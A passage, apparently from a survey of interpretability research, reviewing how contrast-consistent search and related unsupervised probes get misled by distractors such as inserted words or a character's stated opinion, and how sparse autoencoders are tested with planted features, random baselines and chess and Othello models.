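In the third experiment, the model had to infer the opinion. The prompt showed Alice classifying three DBpedia texts and explained that she always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The final text was about a company half the time. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answer on company texts and did well on the others, while PCA and k-means kept giving the correct answer. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate throughout, and T5-11B seemed mostly to separate companies from everything else, with or without the anti-capitalist examples. An opinion the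 model had to infer was therefore a much weaker distractor than a stated one.

The supervised probe worked well in all of these experiments. Farquhar and colleagues scored it on its training examples, which overstates its accuracy, but a later replication with separate test examples measured 94% on the random-word prompts. The activations still contained the correct answer, but the unsupervised methods found something else.

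### How a word in both texts affects their difference

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains how "Banana" can still affect the difference between a pair's activations, even though the word appears in both texts. Language models seem to have separate directions for some combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of two features is present. A combination of the word with the answer doesn't cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other, because the two texts give different answers.

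A simplified version of their derivation shows this. Let s be +1 in the text that calls the review positive and −1 in the text that calls it negative. Let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let r be +1 if the review really is positive and −1 if it isn't. Suppose the activation is

x = s·L + w·W + s·w·M + s·r·T

L is the direction for the answer, W the direction for the inserted word, and M the direction for their combination. T is the truth direction, because s·r is +1 exactly when the answer fits the review. The difference within a pair is then

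x⁺ − x⁻ = 2L + 2w·M + 2r·T

W has cancelled, and normalisation removes 2L. What remains depends on both the inserted word and the truth. If M and T are perpendicular and M is twice as long as T, the first principal component points along M, explains 80% of the variance and separates the pairs by inserted word. The second points along T and explains the other 20%, much as the hard feature ranked below the easy one in the two-feature network. CCS can use M just as well as T, because the value along M also reverses when the answer changes.

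The same formula applies to the stated opinion if w stands for Alice's view, and M then indicates whether the final answer matches it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this direction may track only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, rather than anything Alice believes. Their experiment shows that the methods can miss the truth, but not that they found a representation of a character's opinion.

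### The loss accepts any yes-or-no feature

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from other binary features. For any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, the classifier with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss. Its consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and its confidence loss is 0 because one of h and 1 − h is always 0.

For example, let h be 1 if the question contains a digit. The classifier then outputs "Yes" for "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" and "No" for "Are cats mammals?". Both answers are wrong, but the total loss is zero, its minimum.

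A second theorem covers classifiers that are less than certain. Suppose a classifier gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for the two texts of a pair. Changing these to 0.1 and 0.8 changes the answer from "Yes" to "No", but their sum still differs from 1 by 0.1. Reversing the answers to chosen questions in this way can make any classifier give any other set of answers without changing the loss. The proof uses a corrected confidence loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, because the original slightly favours low probabilities for no good reason.

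These theorems show that such classifiers exist, but CCS only uses weighted sums of the activation and may be unable to express many of them. For example, it can find a classifier based on "contains a digit" only if the activations combine that feature with the answer, as in the M term above. This restriction is weak when there are fewer pairs than activation dimensions, because a weighted sum can then usually produce any pattern of answers to the training questions. In that case, the classifier CCS finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, which is an example of the general problem of non-identifiability.

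In a December 2022 post, before these proofs appeared, Burns argued that only a few features in a model are likely to behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth.

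*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) offers a way to draw up at least part of such a list. It replaces the CCS loss with a calculation that returns a set of perpendicular directions, each scored by how consistently the two texts of a pair fall on opposite sides. The calculation also removes a part of the original objective that favours high-variance directions. If several directions score well, the analyst knows that the pairs contain more than one yes-or-no feature. With the "Banana" prompts, M and T should presumably both appear, but the analyst would still have to decide which of them is truth.

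### Removing the distractor by clustering

Laurito and colleagues propose cluster-norm, which changes only the normalisation. It averages the two activations of each pair, clusters the pairs by these averages, and normalises each cluster separately. CCS or PCA can then run as before.

This can work because, in the formula above, averaging the two activations in a pair cancels every term that contains s and leaves w·W. This average depends on the inserted word but not on the correct answer, so clustering separates the "Banana" pairs from the "Shed" pairs. Within the "Banana" group, w is always +1, so the average activation of the texts that say "positive" is L + W + M, assuming that positive and negative reviews are equally common. Subtracting this average removes the distractor and leaves r·T. The same happens in the "Shed" group.

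Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments with Mistral-7B, an open model, and obtained these accuracies on the sentiment of IMDb reviews:

| Method | Random words | Random words, with Cluster-norm | Stated opinion | Stated opinion, with Cluster-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| PCA | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Supervised probe | 94% | – | 85% | – |

Cluster-norm recovers much of the accuracy lost on the random words but remains well below the supervised probe. The improvement was fairly consistent across five other models, although cluster-norm lowered accuracy with the small model Phi-2 in the stated-opinion experiment. Cluster-norm assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about truth. If it did, clustering could separate the true cases from the false ones, and normalisation would delete the feature the method is meant to find.

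The replication also weakens some of the earlier findings. CCS classified the reviews correctly only 56% of the time when the prompt included Alice's opinion, but few of the CCS classifiers followed that opinion. The rest must have found something else, or nothing in particular. Low accuracy on the reviews doesn't show what a classifier has found, so the second score, against the inserted property, is necessary.

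In the experiment with an unstated opinion, no CCS classifier learned Alice's answers, and PCA was 100% accurate on the company texts. Mistral's own accuracy on these texts fell from 96% to 39% when the examples showed Alice avoiding the word "company". CCS was meant for cases like this, in which a model gives wrong answers while its activations clearly separate right from wrong. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Chinchilla behaved differently because it is ten times as large as Mistral and represents Alice's attitude more strongly.

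### Different wording, and a professor's knowledge

In their last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla whether answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a data set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were true, without inserting a distractor. The unsupervised methods did poorly with a plain prompt. They did better when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths, with or without a statement that a Professor Smith had received these instructions.

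Their argument that such instructions shouldn't matter to a method that detects knowledge is too strong. Burns and colleagues had warned that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether the text is true, which a prompt can affect. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) supports this warning. It found that explicitly asking a model to assess correctness changes the truth directions that labelled probes find, and can help those directions work on other tasks. Directions from early layers seemed to follow surface features of the text and transferred poorly.

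Still, the choice of prompt is a serious problem for an unsupervised method. Picking the prompt with the highest accuracy requires labels, and there is no principled way to choose without them.

Laurito and colleagues repeated this experiment on CommonClaim, another collection of true and false statements, because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. With Mistral-7B, PCA scored 66% on the plain prompt and 79% on both of the others, while CCS scored 66% on the plain prompt and 73% and 76% on the others. Cluster-norm changed none of these figures by more than a percentage point. The supervised probe scored 81% on all three prompts, so the information about truth was still present with the plain prompt but was less prominent.

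The professor prompt also makes it unclear whose knowledge a direction represents, because a model may represent both what is true and what Professor Smith would say. Let c be +1 if the professor would accept the "Yes" text and −1 if he would accept the "No" text. His opinion then adds s·c·C to the activation, where C is another direction. This term has the same form as the truth term s·r·T.

Cluster-norm cannot separate the two. It removed "Banana" because the inserted word left a trace, w·W, in the average of the pair. An opinion printed in the prompt may leave one too, but an opinion that the model works out for itself might not. If it leaves no trace, it cancels from the average just as truth does, and clustering never detects it. Laurito and colleagues state this limitation.

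If the professor is right about every question in the data, r and c are identical, so no method can tell the two directions apart. An experimenter can include questions the professor gets wrong, but only if people already know the answers. The search was motivated by questions beyond human knowledge, and for those nobody can tell which of the two predictions is correct.

Labels help to separate the directions when the facts are known. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied truth probes to models playing characters from other eras. Another probe distinguished falsehoods that people of the time believed from falsehoods they didn't. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the two signals were distinct. The paper cautions, however, that its truth probes may follow how coherent or likely a statement sounds rather than what the model believes.

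*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and it leaves open whether those models rely on them to make predictions.

### Tests on newer models and methods

The models tested in 2022 and 2023 are now several generations old, but the failure has persisted. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Besides CCS and PCA, they included methods in which the model repeatedly labels examples and then uses its own labels as a guide. They also trained classifiers with labels on an easy task, comparing numbers, in the hope that these would work on harder tasks.

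The main task was to identify which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. In one version, the prompt included a statement that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. With this addition, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent in the activations than punctuation or tense.

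Cluster-norm did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA on the prompts with the professor's answer. Its success with random words evidently doesn't carry over to every distractor. This may be because the professor gives a different number for each problem, so the opinions may not form a few clusters as "Banana" and "Shed" do.

Two further tests address the objection that distractors such as "Banana" never occur in real data, by using properties that the texts already had. The LIAR data set contains political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers agreed more with the leaning labels. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all methods still sorted statements by leaning. On comments from news sites, most methods tended to detect toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

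Canavan and colleagues also varied how many of the mathematical solutions in the training data were correct. With only correct solutions, CCS and PCA did much worse, as the formula for normalisation predicts. If r is always +1, the average "Yes" activation includes T, and subtracting it removes the truth direction along with the final word. With only incorrect solutions, CCS and PCA did as well as on balanced data or better. This surprised Canavan and colleagues, since by the same reasoning training only on incorrect solutions should be just as harmful.

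*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested the opposite extreme, a concept with no prominence. Its method searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. The task was to judge which of two poems was better, but the experimenters counted a poem as better only if it mentioned the word "sun". As expected, the method did no better than guessing, since nothing in the prompt or the model favoured that definition. The result confirms that a method given no labels can't find an arbitrary concept merely because the experimenter has it in mind.

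As a possible remedy, Canavan and colleagues combined many directions in the hope that truth was among them. They built classifiers from up to 256 principal components or random directions, weighted by how well the directions agreed with one another or by how well they did on the easy task. Combinations of principal components were the only methods that followed factual accuracy on LIAR when they were supposed to, but no combination worked reliably across the tests. The researchers could tell only because they had labels for the test data. In the applications they have in mind, such as detecting AI misconduct that humans would not notice, a classifier that followed the wrong feature could go undetected until it caused serious harm.

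## Artificial activations with planted features

Researchers who generate activations themselves, without a language model, know every property the activations contain, whereas in the prompt experiments they knew only a few and had to guess at the rest. They choose a set of directions, the *planted features*, and add a few together to make each artificial activation. Then they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on many of these activations and check whether it recovers the chosen directions. Several widely used types of SAE fail to recover most of them, even though they reconstruct the activations fairly well.

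### More features than dimensions

These tests assume *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its layers have dimensions. A layer with 768 units can have at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in D dimensions is typically about 1/√D in magnitude, or 0.04 for D = 768.

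Projecting an activation onto one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature, an error called interference. The error stays small if few features are active at once, which seems plausible for language, since most topics don't come up in most sentences.

Under this hypothesis an activation has the form

x = a_1·f_1 + a_2·f_2 + … + a_m·f_m

where the m feature directions f outnumber the dimensions and most of the amounts a are zero. To make artificial activations, researchers draw the directions at random, decide at random which features are active in each example, draw a strength for each active feature, and add up the result. An SAE rebuilds activations as a sum of exactly this kind, so the data suit it well.

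### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Earlier tests typically planted about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models often have at least 32 times as many latents as the layer has units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used the larger ratio, planting 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. An average of 20 features were active at a time, each at a strength of about 1.

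The cosines between feature directions are around 0.1, so 20 active features add an error of about 0.1·√20 = 0.45 to the reading of any other feature. If all active features had a strength of exactly 1, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would have readings of 1 or more by chance, twice the number of active features.

Korznikov and colleagues gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so neither setting was wrong. They compared four types:

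- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latent values for each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others.
- JumpReLU sets every latent value below a learned threshold to zero.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, each of which has to rebuild the activation by itself. This encourages the smallest dictionary to hold the most general features.

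In the *constant* setting, every feature is active with the same probability, 1 in 160. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost nothing. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. (The best match from 3,200 random directions would have a cosine of roughly 0.34.)

In the *variable* setting, the probabilities range from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, because features in language models also differ greatly in frequency. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

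A dictionary with no relation to the planted features could still explain most of the variance if the encoder chose well from it. If the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of 0.34 with an activation, subtracting the activation's component along that direction removes 0.34², or 12%, of its squared length. If each further step removed the same share of what was left, 20 steps would leave only about 9%.

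The low percentages in the variable setting exaggerate the failure. With this spread of probabilities, the most frequent 8% of the features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%, so the features that TopK missed hardly affect the activations. Missing them still matters to someone who needs a rare feature, but the failure in the constant setting is more serious, because there the three types missed features that were as common as any others.

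Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because its strict limit allows fewer alternative solutions. Whatever the reason, its success shows that the activations contained enough information to recover the features without labels.

### Adding hierarchy and correlation

Real features depend on one another. An activation for "golden retriever" should also contain "dog", and words about law tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to include such relations. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at once. Random correlations also link features across the benchmark.

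They trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents because, they argued, an SAE for a language model always has fewer latents than the model has features. Besides the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between directions, they measured how well each latent detects its best-matching feature. *Precision* is the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, and *recall* is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent activates. The F1 score combines the two and equals 1 only if both are perfect.

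Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, about 0.88, although they explained relatively little variance. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost the same. Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision. Linear probes trained with labels reached an F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so it was possible to detect features from the activations more accurately than the SAEs did.

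Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. This design picks the best-fitting latent, subtracts its contribution and repeats, as in the calculation above. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536, which changes how much the features overlap. With more overlap, the other designs explained less variance, while Matching Pursuit explained more and recovered the features less well. It was evidently using the overlap to improve the reconstruction.

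However, the ranking of the types depends on the set-up. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on SynthSAEBench. With 20 active latents, the average best cosine was 0.64 for TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included, and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. The four types ranked in the same order by explained variance as by recovery, but the level of explained variance was misleading, since Matryoshka still explained 77% of the variance.

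### Feature absorption

Hierarchy creates a problem called *feature absorption*. Suppose a parent feature such as "animal" and a child such as "dog" have perpendicular directions p and c of length one, and the child never occurs without the parent. When both are active at strength 1, the activation is p + c.

An SAE with one latent along p and another along c rebuilds this activation perfectly. Both latents have the value 1, so the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent values, is 2. Another SAE might have one latent along p and another along the normalised sum (p + c)/√2. The second latent alone, at a value of √2, also rebuilds the activation perfectly, with a penalty of only about 1.41. The "animal" latent is therefore 0 whenever the animal is a dog, but it still activates on other animals.

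This second solution scores better on the training objective, even though the first one has the true directions. A score based only on directions would also understate the error. The "animal" latent still has a cosine of 1 with its feature, and the merged latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the child feature. But if a fifth of the animals are dogs, the "animal" latent misses a fifth of its cases. Detecting this requires a measure of when latents are active, such as recall.

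*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a 2026 audit of SAEs on planted features, reports a more extreme mismatch. Up to 77% of the recovered features in a degraded SAE were causally inert, as were 9% in an excellent one, and some of the inert latents had a cosine of almost exactly 1 with the planted feature. A latent that has the right direction but doesn't activate when the feature is present could produce this result.

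Chanin and colleagues (2024) found absorption in language models by using a property that is known for every token, its first letter. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how they trained a linear probe to predict the first letter from the activations and used it to identify the main latents for each letter. They then looked for tokens on which the probe gives the right letter but the main latents fail. The probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, so the failure is in the SAE.

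A latent for words that start with S can miss the word "short". If another latent is active on that token and points along the direction of the probe for S, it has probably absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues confirmed absorption by removing latents and observing the effect. Karvonen and colleagues later measured each latent's contribution to the probe directly, which gives more consistent results across layers.

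Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a related outcome, in which a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction. They consider an objective that charges a fixed price λ for every active latent. Suppose k children are active, each consisting of the parent's direction plus a part of its own of length α. With one latent per child, the cost is kλ. A single parent latent costs λ, plus a reconstruction error of kα² for the missing parts. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

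λ > α²·k/(k − 1)

Two children with α = 0.5 merge once λ exceeds 0.5. The less the children differ, the lower the value of λ at which they merge.

### Too few latents and the wrong sparsity

Correlated features can also mix without any sparsity penalty if the SAE has too few latents, a problem known as *feature hedging*. For example, suppose two perpendicular features have strength 1, and the second is active in half of the cases where the first is active and never otherwise. If an SAE's only latent points along the first feature, the average squared error is 0.5 over the cases where the first feature is active. Tilting the latent 32 degrees towards the second feature lowers this error to 0.19, although the latent then matches neither feature.

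This may explain a pattern in SynthSAEBench. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, explained variance rose while F1 fell slightly.

Their earlier work also found that setting the wrong number of active latents leads to wrong features. The parent and child above show why this happens when the number is too low. If only one latent can be active and both features are present, a latent along p leaves an error of 1, while the merged latent leaves none. Researchers can set the number correctly for artificial activations, but nobody knows the right number for a language model. Even the correct number was not enough for three of the four types that Korznikov and colleagues tested.

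### Random directions on a real model

Researchers cannot count recovered features in a real language model, so they judge SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE needs to learn good features to score well. They trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU and other SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and compared each with three restricted versions. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. In the second, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a random, fixed encoder, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

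Besides explained variance, they used three scores. *Sparse probing* selects the latent that best separates texts that contain a concept, such as a profession, from texts that don't, and measures how accurately that latent classifies new texts. For the editing score, which tests changes to facts, they replaced some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then put Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language of Parisians. For the interpretability score, one language model described a latent from examples, and another used the description to predict where the latent was active.

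These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, the version with directions near their random start scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

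Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. This is somewhat too strong, because no single baseline matches them on every score, and the headline figures use the best baseline for each score. Across models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But the gaps are often small given how severely the baselines are handicapped.

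The baselines are also only partly random. A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that start, which is far above chance in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Raising the minimum to 0.95 reduces this to 0.31. Explained variance then fell to 0.69, but probing and editing remained at 0.64 and 0.68, so the freedom to move away from the random start was not the main reason for those two scores.

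A decoder with random directions is still paired with a trained encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and probing and interpretability depend only on when latents are active. Using a random encoder is a stricter test of whether a latent's meaning has to be learned. Only about 30% of the random encoder's latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

The large number of latents may explain part of the probing result. Among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with a given concept by chance, as happened in the earlier case where the MCC failed on small samples.

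### Networks that never learned anything

Another null control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models with weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, and on the models as they were before training. For each SAE, they had a language model describe 100 latents, then tested whether it could use the descriptions to recognise the tokens on which each latent was active.

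In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially for the larger models. A second control, in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared, scored close to chance.

The difference between the two controls suggests that the descriptions captured which word was present. A random network still gives the word "average" a recognisable vector wherever it occurs, so an SAE can learn an easily described latent for that word. Random weights also preserve superposition, because multiplying a sparse sum of features by any matrix gives a sparse sum of the transformed features.

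Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens, and found a sign of learning that the scores did not show. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In random models, most latents continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. Some earlier comparisons clearly favoured trained models. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that interpretability scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that board games differ from language because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the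 way that a word is.

A high score doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model learned. This holds even if a random network does compute something and the SAE describes it faithfully, which is a fair defence of the SAE.

### Which scores track recovery

Planted features can be used to test the scores themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the standard collection of scores for SAEs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on SynthSAEBench, built artificial versions of three of the scores, and checked whether SAEs with a higher MCC also scored higher on them.

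One of the three was sparse probing, with tasks such as detecting whether a feature or combination of features is active. *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the latents most closely linked to one class and checks that only that class's classifier gets worse. *Spurious correlation removal* starts from a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the latents for the irrelevant attribute.

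The table gives rank correlations with the MCC, where 1 is perfect agreement. The probing tasks here include some features that the SAEs had room for and some that they didn't.

| Score | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1 or 16) | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks recovery fairly well, but targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal don't do so reliably. At its usual setting of ten latents, targeted probe perturbation is unrelated to recovery. Spurious correlation removal works at ten latents, but at 500, better SAEs score lower. Even at ten, an artificial SAE with perfect directions and activations scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma-2-2B, scores on both metrics sometimes fell as training went on. Chanin recommends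 against using either.

Sparse probing has limits too. Probes for single features using 16 latents were more than 99% accurate on almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The score is also noisy. Chanin repeated the one-latent version on a fixed SAE with different random seeds and estimated that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 before the difference means much. Korznikov and colleagues reported a smaller headline gap than this between trained SAEs and random directions (0.72 against 0.69). A newer version of the test, with 113 data sets instead of five, was far more stable.

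He could not test the interpretability and editing scores this way, because planted features have no meaning to describe in words. The two scores closest to what users want from an SAE therefore remain unchecked against known features.

Small improvements are particularly hard to detect. Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design on Gemma-2-2B, training each from three random seeds. On several scores, including one-latent sparse probing, a different variant ranked first for each seed.

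### Whether two SAEs find the same features

Researchers can test SAEs without planted features by training two on the same activations with different random seeds. If one SAE recovers features that are really in the activations, the other should recover them too. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained from different seeds share only about 30% of their features.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) reported how this kind of agreement depends on the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same reference latent with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

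For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the shared fraction was 2.2% at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. For the original kind of SAE, which uses an L1 penalty, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. Reconstruction needed far less data to get close to the reference. More data didn't consistently reduce absorption, as one would expect if the training objective itself favours absorption.

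Agreement was much higher under a looser criterion, which required only that a latent's encoder and decoder have the same counterpart in the reference, regardless of cosine similarity. At 5 million tokens, 66.6% of the BatchTopK latents met it. But latents matched this way can respond to different things: in one pair from another SAE, the small-data latent responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

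In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the two latents have the same index among thousands, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions stay close to their starting values early in training. Some of the looser agreement may therefore come from the shared start rather than the data. The strict figures are also more striking, because runs with different seeds would presumably agree even less.

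Latents can reflect real structure even when agreement is low. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to the reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that reappear across seeds. An analyst could then trust the subspace without trusting any single latent in it, as with the sine and cosine components of a circle.

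*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even with the same decoder directions, two SAEs can meet the same limit on reconstruction error but activate different latents for some inputs. This can happen when more than one sparse combination of dictionary directions produces the same vector. Agreement between SAEs also doesn't imply that their features are correct. Two SAEs trained on the parent and child above would both tend to learn the merged latent, because it gives a lower training loss.

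### The assumptions behind planted data

In all the tests with planted features, the experimenter builds the activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, which is the structure SAEs are designed to find. Real networks may be different. For example, the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku lies on a curve, which no set of separate directions describes naturally. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this limitation and add that nobody knows how many features, how much correlation or how much hierarchy would be realistic.

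They reply that the benchmark gives a lower bound. If a type of SAE fails when its assumptions hold exactly, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on a language model, where they may not hold. So the objection weakens a good result on planted data much more than a bad one.

The reply depends on the artificial problem being no harder than the real one, which is not guaranteed. Korznikov and colleagues made their task easier by leaving out correlation and hierarchy, but harder by packing their features into only 100 dimensions. The interference from active features was about 0.45 of a typical feature's strength, compared with roughly 0.2 in SynthSAEBench. Features in a trained network may also interfere less than random directions do, as they did in the small attention model of Franco and colleagues.

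However, TopK recovered nearly every feature in the constant setting from the same crowded activations, so the difficulty of the data can't explain why the three types failed there. The accuracy of the labelled probes in SynthSAEBench supports a similar but weaker conclusion, because a method without labels might not be able to match that accuracy.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and argue that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, not the hypothesis that features are directions. Their results show that current designs would struggle even if the hypothesis were true. But the results can't show that it is true of language models, where SAEs may struggle both because of their design and training and because the hypothesis is false.

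A design that does well on planted features may not do well on real ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the handicapped versions of TopK came about as close to their trained version as the handicapped versions of other types did to theirs, and Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's success was specific to their artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns known from language models, such as Matryoshka's good scores despite poor reconstruction. This is some evidence that the two settings are alike, but the language-model scores come from SAEBench, and Chanin's audit found several of them unreliable.

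## Models trained on games and sequences with a known hidden state

Artificial activations may not resemble those of real networks. For a more realistic test, researchers can train an ordinary transformer on data from a process they fully understand, such as a board game or a simple random machine. Training then determines the activations, but researchers can still compute the process's state for every input. In these models, decompositions recovered much of the known state, though seldom with one component per cause. Some apparent failures arose because researchers compared the components with the wrong causes.

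### Chess and Othello transcripts

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two transformers, each with eight layers and 512 units per layer. One was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, and the other on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any line of opposing discs enclosed between two of their own.

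The models receive only a list of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and learn to predict how it continues. The text never shows the board, but replaying the moves gives the exact position of every piece. The chess model's moves are legal 99.8% of the time. Earlier studies had read the board from both models' activations with linear probes.

Karvonen and colleagues described the board as a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether there is a white knight on f3. Twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares give 768 properties for chess, and two colours of disc give 128 for Othello. For chess they added strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. They then trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations after the sixth layer and gave each SAE two scores.

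### Scoring a latent for a knight on f3

The first score, *coverage*, takes the latent that best detects each property and averages over the properties:

coverage = (1/|G|) · Σ max F1(latent, property), summed over the properties in G

A latent counts as "on" when its value exceeds some fraction of its highest recorded value. The maximum runs over all latents and over fractions from 0 to 0.9.

One latent in the chess model detects a knight on f3 that belongs to the player about to move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 positions have such a knight. The latent might then do as follows:

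| Fraction of highest value | Positions where it is on | Of these, with the knight | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 270 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 250 | 240 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 120 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The property contributes 0.87 to the average, unless another latent does better.

The second score, *board reconstruction*, allows several latents to share a property. Using 1,000 games, the researchers list every property that each latent indicates with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a piece is on a square if any latent listed for that property is active. They compare each predicted board with the real one, again by F1, and average the scores over positions.

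A second latent might be on only when there is a pawn on e4 as well as the knight on f3. If it is on in 90 positions, its F1 for the knight is 0.46, so it adds nothing to coverage. But if the first latent missed the knight in 50 of those 90 positions, the two latents together find 290 of the 300 knights with ten false alarms. An SAE whose latents stand for configurations of pieces can therefore reconstruct the board well and still have low coverage.

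### SAEs, probes and random weights

The best results for piece positions were:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

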